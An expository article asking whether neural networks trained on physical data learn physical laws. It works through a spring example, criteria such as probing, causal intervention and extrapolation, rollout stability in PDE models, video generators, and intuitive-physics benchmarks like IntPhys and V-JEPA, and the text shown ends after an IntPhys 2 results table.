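# Do neural networks trained on physical data learn physical laws?

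## What it means for a network to learn a physical law

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. When the examples come from physics (positions of planets, video of falling objects, the velocity of a fluid at many points), the trained network can often predict, with very small errors, how a record outside its training data continues. Physicists usually make such predictions from a law, which is a short mathematical statement that holds for every system of a given kind. It is an open question how often a network's accuracy depends on anything like such a law, and researchers have used quite different tests to study it.

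### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

The standard comparison comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to conclude that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The textbook chapter *Few-Body Problems* notes that his first and third laws describe the shape of an orbit rather than how position and velocity change with time. His second law, that the line from sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, gives the timing. Together, the three laws predict where a planet will be, but they don't include forces and can't be used to predict the motion of a pendulum.

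Isaac Newton's account starts from forces. Two bodies attract each other with a force F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A force changes a body's velocity at a rate proportional to the force and inversely proportional to the body's mass. Kepler's ellipses follow from these laws, as does much that Kepler could not have calculated. *Newton's Laws of Dynamics*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, mentions pendulums, weights on springs and the slight departures from Kepler's laws that planets cause by disturbing one another.

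In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can make the same step. The network they tested predicted orbits almost perfectly, but after further training on forces it produced a nonsensical force law.

People disagree about whether a network that predicts accurately also needs to learn the underlying law. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that early astronomers predicted eclipses and planetary positions with high precision without understanding gravity, and describes a view on which a model only needs to predict accurately and efficiently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) links this view to the logical positivists, who distrusted claims about things nobody could observe, and argues that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. The first view is hard to fault for a fixed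 task in fixed conditions, but it is weaker when the conditions change.

### States, trajectories and laws

The state of a system is the set of quantities that determine its future. For bodies under gravity, these are their positions, velocities and masses. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* explains that, given the initial values of these quantities, Newton's laws completely determine what happens next. A trajectory is a sequence of observations of one system over time. These observations usually include only part of the state, such as the positions without the velocities and masses. In next-state prediction, researchers train a network to predict the next observation from the earlier ones.

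A law here means a differential equation, du/dt = F(u), where the rule F takes the present state u and gives its rate of change. Newtonian mechanics is a second-order law because it gives accelerations. For a planet around a fixed sun, and for a short enough time step, the next position therefore depends only on the current and previous ones. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to steer networks towards either ellipses or forces. For several bodies, the solution generally has no explicit formula, so one applies F repeatedly in small steps.

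Next-state prediction rewards a network for matching the trajectory. Nothing in the training score refers to F.

### Three ways to continue one oscillation

A weight on a spring obeys the law a = −x, where a is its acceleration and x is its displacement, in units where the stiffness divided by the mass is 1. It oscillates with angular frequency 1. Suppose someone pulls the weight to x = 1, lets go, and records its position every 0.1 time units. At least three procedures reproduce this record.

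One is a fitted curve, x = cos(time). Another is a recurrence that uses the last two observations and nothing else:

x(t+1) = 1.990008 x(t) − x(t−1)

Here t counts observations, and the coefficient is 2 cos(0.1), which follows from the trigonometric identity for cos(A+B) + cos(A−B). The third procedure integrates the force equation using a scheme from Feynman's lectures that computes velocities at half-steps (Boyce, 2025, *Feynman's second-order accurate method*). The first half-step gives a velocity of −0.05, so the weight moves to 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995. The acceleration there is −0.995, so the velocity becomes −0.1495 and the next position is 0.98005.

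| Time | Fitted cosine | Recurrence | Force equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9553 | 0.9553 | 0.9553 |
| 0.5 | 0.8776 | 0.8776 | 0.8775 |
| 1.0 | 0.5403 | 0.5403 | 0.5400 |
| 10.0 | −0.8391 | −0.8390 | −0.8368 |

After a hundred steps the largest gap is about 0.002, which modest measurement noise would hide. The force equation is the physical law, but it has the largest error of the three procedures on this record because it uses finite steps.

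If the spring is four times as stiff, one number in the force equation changes, giving a = −4x. The scheme then gives −0.4192 at time 1, where the true value is −0.4161. The old cosine still gives 0.5403, and the old recurrence still oscillates at the same frequency. Both can be refitted to new observations, but neither specifies how its numbers depend on the spring's stiffness.

A changed time step sorts the procedures differently. With observations every 0.2 units, the cosine and the force equation carry on as before. The recurrence, given the first two values 1 and 0.9801, returns 0.9503 where the truth is 0.9211. It would need the coefficient 1.960133, which is also exactly the one that the stiffer spring requires at the old time step. The coefficient depends only on frequency multiplied by time step, so it mixes up the spring and the clock. (A larger initial pull gives yet another grouping.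 The recurrence copes, and the cosine with its fixed height does not.)

Finally, the integration computes the force per unit of mass at every step, and at time 1 it is about −0.54. The recurrence never computes this force, but the information is implicit in its coefficient. A person who knows the time step can calculate (1.990008 − 2)/0.01 = −0.9992, which is close to the law's −1. A network trained on the record could use any of the three procedures, or a blend of them, and be equally accurate on similar records.

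### How far data fix the law

Even if we require the law to be a differential equation, one trajectory doesn't determine which equation it is. In the motion above, x² + v² = 1 at every moment, where v is the velocity, so the laws a = −x and a = −x(x² + v²) agree exactly on the whole trajectory. If the weight is instead released from rest at x = 2, they give initial accelerations of −2 and −8. Recording that second trajectory rules out the second law, but adding the term x(x² + v² − 1)(x² + v² − 4) to a = −x gives another law that fits both trajectories, because the term is zero on both.

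Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues prove a general version in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025). If a system has a conserved quantity (a function of the state, such as energy, that stays constant along a trajectory), then no single trajectory is enough to determine its law, even if the law is known to be analytic (described by a power series near every point). For a chaotic system, one trajectory can be enough, because it can pass through enough of the space of possible states. This is true in principle of the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic model with three variables.

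The theorem covers finitely many trajectories and a very large class of candidate laws. Shumaylov and colleagues say that prior knowledge, such as a known conservation law or a restriction to a few simple terms, can restore a unique answer. Networks also often train on millions of trajectories, which leaves little room for unusual alternative laws within the range the data cover, although such alternatives remain possible outside it.

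The same thing happens with partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate the rates of change of a field in space and time. In *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) repeat an example in which a single wave of fixed shape satisfies both the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a nonlinear equation for waves, and a much simpler equation that carries any shape along at a constant speed. No algorithm can tell from this wave alone which equation governs it. A second wave of a different height would rule out the simpler equation, because taller waves travel faster under the Korteweg–De Vries equation. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) defines the distance between two ordinary differential equations as the worst-case separation of their solutions over a prescribed set of starting conditions. By this measure, the distance between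 the two spring laws above is zero if every starting condition has x² + v² = 1, and positive otherwise.

How a network behaves beyond its data depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to choose when several fit the data. Every learner has to favor some functions over others. Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function at all could have produced the data.

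### Six criteria

Six kinds of evidence recur in the research: accurate prediction, extrapolation, the presence of the right quantities inside the network, causal use of those quantities, transfer to new tasks, and expression as a compact equation. A network can show any one of these without having learned the law.

A network that predicts accurately on new data similar to its training data has, like the fitted cosine, captured regularities that hold across the training range, not just the individual examples. But *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports a network that approximates the motion of objects while violating conservation of energy. Conversely, a large error does not always mean that the predicted motion breaks physical laws. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six video generators to show a hanging object during an earthquake. When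 they removed small added modules from one generator, its error grew 4.5-fold, mostly because the object now swung like a pendulum about a tenth too short. The motion still passed all three of their tests of pendulum behaviour.

Extrapolation means success in an out-of-distribution test, one on conditions outside the range of the training data. In *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), an LSTM, a type of network with a running memory, followed a driven system closely until the strength and frequency of the external driving changed, and then went wrong although the system's law had stayed the same. Passing such a test shows that the learned rule holds beyond the training examples, but not that it is the law. The recurrence handles every starting displacement and fails only when the spring or the clock changes, so the result depends on which conditions the tester thinks to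 vary.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a network may lack information about an object's state rather than knowledge of the law. When given a single starting frame, one of the six generators left its object hanging motionless at 60°. After two seconds of real swinging, it moved the object properly, and the period even lengthened with the size of the swing, as a real pendulum's does. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the generator had lacked the state, not the law. They count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever form the law takes inside the network, so extrapolation is close to sufficient for them. Most of the other criteria exist because many researchers want more evidence than extrapolation.

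Presence concerns the network's activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute. Researchers usually test for it with a linear probe, a linear map fitted from the activations of a frozen network (one whose weights they leave unchanged) to a quantity of interest, such as a force. If the probe predicts the force on new inputs, the activations carry that information in an accessible form. But the input may already carry it. For the spring, the force is just −x, so a probe can predict it from the raw data without a network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a subtler case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* By a theorem of Floris Takens, a window of successive measurements of a single number generally contains a smoothly distorted copy of the entire system's state, so finding such a copy inside a network is weak evidence that the network built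 it. Li and colleagues propose comparing the probe with an equally simple map from the input, or from a random transformation of it.

A stricter criterion is whether the network uses a quantity to produce its output. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, changing an internal activation and observing whether the output changes as predicted. The test is needed because a layer may encode a quantity in a part of its activations that later layers don't use. Passing shows that the output depends on the quantity, but not whether the network combines it with other quantities by the right formula, or over what range.

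For this reason, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, treat accuracy, decodable presence, causal use and range of validity as separate claims. They study a network that turns recordings of a walking person into radar signals. They rescale the person's speed towards the radar by a series of factors and check whether the network's frequencies change by the same factors, as the Doppler law requires. They then copy activations from the rescaled run into the original one to find the parts responsible. Half of the components accounted for 91% of the agreement with the law. *LAWFUL* is a workshop paper on one small network, and its claim covers only the relationship between speed and frequency.

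Researchers test transfer to new tasks with fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a new, usually small, task. If a network organises its inputs by their physical state, it should need only a few examples of another function of that state to generalise well. Success suggests that the network organises its inputs this way. With plenty of examples, though, the network can learn the new task from scratch, so the dataset has to be small, and an untrained network is a useful comparison. Some tasks are also too easy to be informative. For example, a network that had learned only the spring recurrence would learn to output the force almost at once, since it need only flip a sign.

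The last criterion is whether what the network has learned can be written as a compact equation. Researchers can look for one with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. They can run it on the network's predictions or on some internal part, and they can read any formula it finds, test it elsewhere and compare it with textbooks. But if the predictions are accurate, a search run on them may return the textbook law whatever the network does inside, because the data obey that law. A compact equation also isn't necessarily the physical law. The recurrence, for example, has only two terms and one constant, but it doesn't include force.

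### Three meanings of "world model"

Researchers often frame the question as whether a network has a "world model". *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no precise definition. At least three definitions are in use.

The oldest sense in this literature concerns predictive usefulness. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a large network to compress and predict an artificial agent's surroundings, and a small controller that used those predictions to act. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the same sense, describing an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions. Any of the three spring procedures would qualify if it predicted well enough for the task.

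Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states together with a map that assigns each input to one of them. A network has learned the world model if its inductive bias favours functions that depend on the input only through the state assigned to it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead require a simple map from the network's activations to a simplified picture of the world, with no equally simple map to that picture from the input or the output. As a further condition, the network's internal representation of that picture must causally affect its output. Perfect accuracy is not enough under their definition, and they give the example of a lookup table that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe. They deliberately leave out whether the network can simulate what happens next.

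Liu and colleagues require a network to learn the governing mechanism, the simple invariant rule that generates the data, and call prediction "necessary but not sufficient". Yet they also describe a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that continues ellipses as having a "Keplerian world model", so usage is loose even within one paper.

Whether a network has learned a physical law can depend on the definition used. The spring recurrence predicts well, and the two successive positions it uses determine the weight's position and velocity if the spring and time step are known. It therefore arguably meets the first two definitions, but it fails the third.

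## Long predictions and tests outside the training range

A network's behavior is the easiest evidence to collect about it. Two tests go beyond ordinary next-state prediction. In a rollout, a tester makes a long prediction by feeding the network's outputs back in as inputs. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions outside the training range. A network that had learned the right law should do well on both, except that in some systems even predictions from the exact law soon diverge from the true path.

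### How errors grow in a rollout

During training, a next-state predictor usually receives true observations as input, but in a rollout it receives them only at the start. After that, the tester feeds each prediction back to the network in place of a new observation. Every later input therefore contains some error, and each step adds more error.

Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error ε. After n steps the total error is

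ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose each prediction step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error of ε. If a is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε. If a is 1, it reaches 100ε after a hundred steps, and if a is 1.1, it reaches about 138,000ε. Real networks don't have a single constant a, but the example shows why a small one-step error, which is all that ordinary next-state training measures, doesn't guarantee a good rollout.

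### Drift, chaos and blow-up

Small errors in a learned rule can accumulate over a long prediction. Suppose a network learns the spring recurrence from the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.990008 x(t) − x(t−1), but with a coefficient of 1.9901 instead of 1.990008. Its one-step error is below 0.0001, and it still produces a steady oscillation, but the oscillation is slightly slow and lags by about 7% of a cycle after 1,000 steps.

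If the network instead gets the first coefficient right but multiplies the last term by 1.001, the one-step error is at most about 0.001 at first. But the swing grows 1.6-fold in 1,000 steps and 148-fold in 10,000. With 0.999 in place of 1.001, it shrinks to under 1% of its original size in 10,000 steps. A frictionless spring conserves energy, so its swing should stay the same size, and both errors are unphysical drift. When the growth continues unchecked, researchers say the rollout blows up.

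Chaos is a property of the physical system, not a fault in the network. In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart exponentially under the true law until they differ as much as two states picked at random. Any error, even from rounding, therefore eventually makes the predicted path wrong.

*PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions of a turbulent two-dimensional flow with a reference solution computed on a 2048 × 2048 grid. A conventional solver applying the same equation on a 64 × 64 grid stays well correlated with the reference (above 0.8) for 2.8 seconds, and one on a 1024 × 1024 grid does so for 8.8 seconds. Each doubling of the resolution adds only 1.2 to 2.0 seconds. Chaos isn't the only cause of the lost correlation, because coarse grids also misrepresent small eddies. A plain network trained on reference data reduced to 64 × 64 points stays above the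 same threshold for 9.7 seconds. This is longer than solvers that have the correct law written into them, so we can't tell which method contains the law just from how long its predictions stay accurate.

Different failures need different measures. Pointwise error compares each predicted value with the true one, and it works well when errors accumulate gradually. In a chaotic system, it is useful only until the predicted and true paths separate. After that, blurred predictions score better than realistic ones, because a realistic but unrelated state has an error of about 1.4 times the field's natural variation, while a featureless average has an error equal to that variation.

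An energy spectrum shows how much of a flow's energy is at each spatial scale, so it reveals blurring. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) reports that in tests on a turbulent flow, the spatial error still looked reasonable while the spectral error grew much more severe. Neural operators, which map one function to another and are meant to work on any grid, lost fine detail fastest.

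When a rollout is too long to follow the exact path, it can be judged by long-run statistics, such as the average flow or the frequency of extreme values. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes a generative model that keeps correct flow statistics over longer rollouts. This is limited evidence that the model has learned the law, since recorded states played back in random order would also have the right spectrum and averages.

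Checking the size of the predicted values is often enough to detect blow-up. *Geometry-aware Incremental Neural Operator for Long-Horizon PDE prediction* (2026) reports that several networks diverged on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test case. The equation's true solutions remain bounded, so chaos doesn't explain a prediction that grows without limit.

### Training for stable rollouts

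The best-known remedy is to add noise to the training inputs. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, simulated water, sand and a sticky material called goop as thousands of particles. Their graph network computes a vector, called a message, for each pair of nearby particles and combines the messages at each particle. After ten rounds, it outputs accelerations, which a fixed formula uses to update the velocities and positions.

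The network was trained only on single steps. In a rollout, its own errors would therefore give it slightly wrong inputs, unlike those in its training data. It would make larger errors on these, and its later inputs would be even less accurate. To prevent this, training included small random noise in the input velocities. On goop, an intermediate amount of noise gave the most accurate rollouts, even though one-step accuracy got worse as the noise increased.

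Unrolled training runs the network for several steps and scores the later predictions, so that the network learns from inputs containing its own errors. According to the 2023 survey, early work found that training on full rollouts did worse than one-step training, and several groups then unrolled only a few steps. One version that needs less computation is the pushforward trick, which *PDESpectralRefiner* (2025) describes as passing the training signal back through only a few of the unrolled steps.

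The trick doesn't always help. When Lippe and colleagues tried it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, rollouts stayed accurate for 75.4 seconds, exactly as long as without it. They traced the problem to the weak components of the solution, which is a sum of strong long waves and much weaker short ones. A training score based on squared error therefore depends almost entirely on the long waves. But the equation has a nonlinear term, the solution multiplied by its own slope, that mixes the waves, so errors in the short waves spread to the long ones and eventually spoil the forecast.

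PDE-Refiner makes a first prediction and then improves it in several passes. In each pass, it adds random noise to the current prediction, has the network estimate the noise, and subtracts the estimate. The noise hides any detail weaker than itself, so the network has to reconstruct that detail from the previous state. Later passes use less noise, so they work on weaker detail. Three passes lengthened the accurate rollout to 97.5 seconds.

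A control experiment supports the paper's explanation. On a coarse version of the data, with only 32 spatial points and most of the short waves missing, PDE-Refiner did about as well as ordinary training. One-step accuracy was again misleading in another comparison. Giving the ordinary network two past states instead of one improved its next-step predictions but shortened its accurate rollout to 61.7 seconds.

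### How PDE foundation models fare

A PDE foundation model is a large network trained on many simulated physical systems and reused for others. Walrus is one of the largest, with 1.3 billion weights and training data from nineteen kinds of system, including fluids, plasmas and sound. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Walrus and three other foundation models on small sets of new simulations, and trained two smaller networks from scratch on the same number of simulations. They compared the average error over frames 10 to 20 with the average over a longer stretch, usually frames 10 to 100.

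The main error measure divides the error by the field's own spatial variation, so predicting the average everywhere scores about 1. The error was larger over the longer stretch in 140 of 144 cases, and the median increase was 2.04-fold. At first, 104 cases scored below 1, but only 53 did over the full rollout. Twelve rollouts had errors above 10, and the worst, from a model called GPhyT, reached about 10¹².

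Walrus had the lowest long-rollout error in 16 of 24 comparisons, but its median increase in error from the short stretch to the full rollout was 2.70-fold, above the overall median. The table below covers the largest training sets that all the models shared. Each cell gives the error for the short stretch, then for the full rollout. FNO is a Fourier neural operator trained from scratch, and DPOT, like Walrus, is a foundation model.

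| System | FNO | DPOT | Walrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow past a cylinder | 0.004 / 0.015 | 0.039 / 0.500 | 0.036 / 0.568 |
| Fluid and moving structure | 0.380 / 1.170 | 0.196 / 0.792 | 0.109 / 0.740 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.210 / 0.411 | 0.023 / 0.030 | 0.026 / 0.061 |

The cylinder row is the most informative. The FNO's error stays at 0.015 over the whole rollout, so the flow is predictable over that period, and chaos can't explain why the foundation models end up with errors above 0.5. In the reaction–diffusion row, DPOT's error hardly grows, but the model's original training data included the collection this dataset comes from.

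The benchmark is a preprint, and it compares complete training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Its error measures can't distinguish between a lag, a loss of amplitude and a violated conservation law. Still, it gives little reason to think that broad training on physics produces a reliable simulator by default. Such training does usually improve the simulator, since at least one foundation model beat both networks trained from scratch in 21 of the 24 long-rollout comparisons.

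Results look worse over longer rollouts. In *Stabilizing Autoregressive PDE Foundation Model Rollouts with Event-Triggered Context Healing*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran DPOT on 43 cylinder flows of 3,990 frames each. Its errors averaged 48% for velocity and 64% for pressure. The researchers then compared its forecasts with readings from 12 simulated pressure sensors on the cylinder, and when the mismatch exceeded 5%, a second network rebuilt the flow from those readings. Correcting only about 15% of the forecast windows this way cut the errors to 6% and 7%. The improvement came from the new sensor readings, so it isn't evidence that DPOT had learned the law better.

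### A law or a correction

The same doubt applies to stability that comes from training noise. Suppose the trainer adds a small amount n to the input velocity of a particle in free fall. By Newton's law, the particle's acceleration is still g. But Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues subtract the added noise when they compute the target, so the network learns to output g − n (with time measured in steps). The −n term cancels the noise and is not part of the law of gravity. The network receives five recent velocities for each particle, so an implausible jump between them can reveal part of n.

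*Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) adds noise during training to help the network correct inaccuracies from earlier steps. Liu and colleagues also use noisy contexts in their orbit transformers. The networks may still have learned a law, but a stable rollout reflects both the law and the correction, and the rollout alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

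The particle simulator provides better evidence because it generalised far beyond its training scenes. After training on scenes with at most about 2,500 particles, it ran a scene with 85,000 particles and 32 times the area for 5,000 steps. The results looked plausible, and Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues take such tests to suggest a more general understanding of the materials. The simulator could not have done this by looking up whole training scenes. However, each particle interacts only with its neighbours, and a particle's surroundings in a huge pool of water are much like those in a small one. The test is therefore evidence of a reusable local rule, but weaker evidence of how that rule would perform under unfamiliar local conditions. The designers also built some of the physics into the network by having it output accelerations and giving it only relative positions.

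PDE-Refiner's gains are easier to attribute to a more faithful update, because its individual steps are more accurate at nearly all wavelengths. But Lippe and colleagues tested it mostly on trajectories similar to the training data and left extrapolation for later work.

One way to tell whether a model has learned a law or a correction is to start it from a state that is physically valid but unusual. A model that has learned the law will continue from that state, whereas a correction learned from the training data may pull the prediction back towards states like those in the data.

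### Balls that change speed without a force

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found this kind of pull in video generators. Text prompts make generators hard to test because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple may fall in the video only because the prompt described it falling. Kang and colleagues trained generators from scratch on simulated videos and supplied only the opening frames, with no text.

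Kang and colleagues trained networks of 22 to 310 million weights on videos of basic scenes, which showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without loss of energy, or a ball falling along a parabola. They used 30,000 to 3 million videos per scene. The three opening frames were enough to determine the balls' velocities. They tested the networks in three regimes by measuring the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

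The familiar regime used new videos with sizes and speeds from the training range. For constant motion, the velocity error fell from 0.022 with the smallest network and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. Measuring the true videos in the same way gives an error of 0.010, so there was little left to improve.

Outside the training range, the largest network's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range. More data did not reliably help. The middle-sized network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when its dataset grew from 30,000 to 300,000 videos, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger network, with 456 million weights, did no better.

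The third regime tested new combinations of familiar objects. The videos showed a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight types, falling and colliding. Of the 70 possible combinations, Kang and colleagues used up to 60 for training and kept 10 for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically implausible when the network had trained on 6 combinations, 18% with 30, and 10% with 60. For a smaller network trained on all 60, the figure was 24%. Kang and colleagues credit the improvement to the variety of combinations, but each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data also grew tenfold between 6 combinations and 60.

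### Do the generators copy the nearest case?

In one test of how the predictions went wrong, Kang and colleagues trained the network on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0), with none in between. Given the opening frames of a ball moving at an intermediate speed, the network tended to slow it down or speed it up until it resembled one of the training groups. No force acted on the ball, so these predictions violate the law of inertia.

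In a second test, the network was trained on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. When given slower balls, it generated motion that was too fast. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, slow balls sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network was matching the slow ball to a leftward training example. A ball moving right at 1 differs in velocity by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5, which is not much more than its difference of 3 from one moving right at 4.

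They also tested which features decide the match. After training on red balls and blue squares, they showed the network a blue ball, and the network turned it into a blue square. It also turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour outweighed shape. Similar tests with other pairs of features ranked colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape. They conclude from these tests that the networks generalise by imitating the closest training example rather than by abstracting a rule.

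There is strong evidence that the network's predictions are pulled towards its training data, but literal copying doesn't explain all the results. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap in the training speeds, the network handled most of the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, it also did well on velocity combinations surrounded by training examples, but badly on those outside. A network that only copied the nearest training example would have made errors inside the gaps too. The results fit a smooth function that is accurate between its training examples and unreliable beyond them. Such a function is still different from the law of inertia, which has the same form at every speed.

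It is also unclear how far the result extends to large commercial-scale generators, which learn from far more varied video. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues in the previous section, adapted generators did reproduce pendulum behaviour in unseen cases. The two studies don't directly conflict, because they differ in the networks, the training and how far the tests lie from familiar examples. The survey *World Models* concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce laws as hard constraints. This is a fair description, but a network could learn a law quite accurately without anything in its design enforcing it.

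### What behaviour can rule out

The changing speeds show that these generators do not apply the law of inertia at every speed. Missing information is a poor explanation, since the opening frames fix the velocity. The video compressor is also an unlikely cause, because when Kang and colleagues passed true videos through it, the velocity error rose only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. Missing information is a more plausible explanation for errors in other scenes. For example, whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a difference of one pixel, and then even perfect knowledge of mechanics would not settle the outcome.

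Failure outside the training range also does not show whether the network uses a correct rule or a good interpolation inside that range, since both give nearly the same frames there. Success would be ambiguous too, as it was for the spring recurrence, because a generator that kept every ball at its original speed might only be repeating the last displacement between frames.

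## Surprise at impossible events in video models

Kang and colleagues judged their generators by the videos they produced. Another way to test a network is to give it two clips, one physically possible and one impossible, and compare how badly it predicts each. Psychologists developed this method, called violation of expectation, for infants, who can't describe what they expect.

### From looking time to prediction error

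An infant in such an experiment watches two scenes that are alike except that one is physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both, but in one it never comes out. Researchers usually time how long the infant looks at each scene and interpret longer looking as surprise. Infants may also look longer at a scene because they prefer its colours or movement. Experimenters reduce this problem with habituation trials before the test (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*).

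For a network, surprise means prediction error. The network receives a few frames of a clip and predicts what follows, and the surprise at time t is

S(t) = ‖predicted future − observed future‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The tester repeats this along the clip and takes the average or the maximum. A pair counts as correct if the impossible clip has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

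*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the method's assumption that if a network's predictions capture real physical principles, plausible videos will yield lower surprise than implausible ones. Testers then infer the converse, that a network with lower surprise for plausible videos has captured physical principles. This inference can be wrong because lower surprise can have other causes.

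Most of the concepts tested come from infant research. Objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish, even while hidden (object permanence), and they don't teleport (continuity). They keep their shape and colour (shape and colour constancy) and don't pass through each other (solidity). They fall when nothing holds them up (gravity and support). Their motion doesn't change spontaneously (inertia), and an object moves when a similar moving object hits it (collision).

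### IntPhys and PLATO

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) turned the infant method into a benchmark for artificial systems, using simulated videos to test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. In 2020 Riochet and others built a system that used masks outlining each object. It chose the wrong clip in 12% of permanence pairs, 21% of shape pairs and 41% of continuity pairs, while people were wrong in 12.5%, 14.5% and 30%.

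PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues published in 2022, also represents a scene object by object. It learns its physical expectations from visual experience, according to *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026). Piloto and colleagues also introduced another set of test videos, called Physical Concepts. Both systems were designed to divide a scene into objects, which left open whether a general-purpose video network could do as well without that design.

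### V-JEPA

Garrido and colleagues tested this with V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. Its encoder converts each small patch of video into a list of numbers, called a representation. During training, the encoder receives a video with large blocks missing, and a predictor estimates the representations of those blocks. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the correct representations from the full video. Because V-JEPA never has to reproduce pixels, its encoder can discard details that are hard to predict. To measure surprise, the tester hides the later frames of a video, and the predictor estimates their representations from the earlier ones.

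The training data combined about 650,000 ten-second clips of activities, 200,000 short clips of actions such as throwing or uncovering something, and 1.2 million tutorial videos totaling about 15 years of footage. None of the benchmarks was in the training data.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, both simulated, and in 62% on InfLevel-lab, which consists of real footage. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts missing pixels, was only marginally better than networks with random weights, as were two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models' scores can't be compared directly with the others, because these models output text and the researchers had to ask them which clip was impossible. Gemini failed to choose in 10–15% of cases, which were counted as errors.

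The results by concept come from a smaller V-JEPA trained only on the tutorial videos. The table gives the percentage of pairs this model got right for each concept on which it did significantly better than untrained networks.

| Concept | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
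| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on GRASP for colour constancy, solidity or collision. It also failed on solidity and gravity in InfLevel-lab, but there the answer depends on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, so those two failures are weak evidence about its understanding of physics. The GRASP failures on solidity and collision matter more because both involve how objects act on one another, which is also what a law of force describes.

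The best evidence for V-JEPA comes from violations hidden behind a screen. On the private IntPhys test set, the largest version gave the impossible clip a higher surprise score (prediction error) than the matched possible clip in over 99% of such pairs. There is no visible jump at the moment of the violation, so the prediction error must depend on information from before the object disappeared. When the clips were unmatched, however, an impossible clip had a lower surprise score than a possible one 28–44% of the time, depending on the concept, which is close to the 30–47% for people.

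Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to acquire intuitive physics. A network they trained on only 128 hours of tutorial video scored over 70% on every IntPhys concept. However, they chose the number of input frames that gave the best score for each concept, so the accuracies are closer to the best the network can do than to its typical performance.

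### IntPhys 2

Most of this success disappeared on a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,416 realistic clips made with a game engine. The clips test permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape), continuity and solidity. As in the original benchmark, each scene has four clips. In one scene, a ball rolls along a path, with a brick on it in two of the clips. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, and bouncing off is possible only with it. If a network's error depended only on the ball's motion, it would get either the pair with the brick or the pair without it right, but not both, so it would score 50%.

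| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
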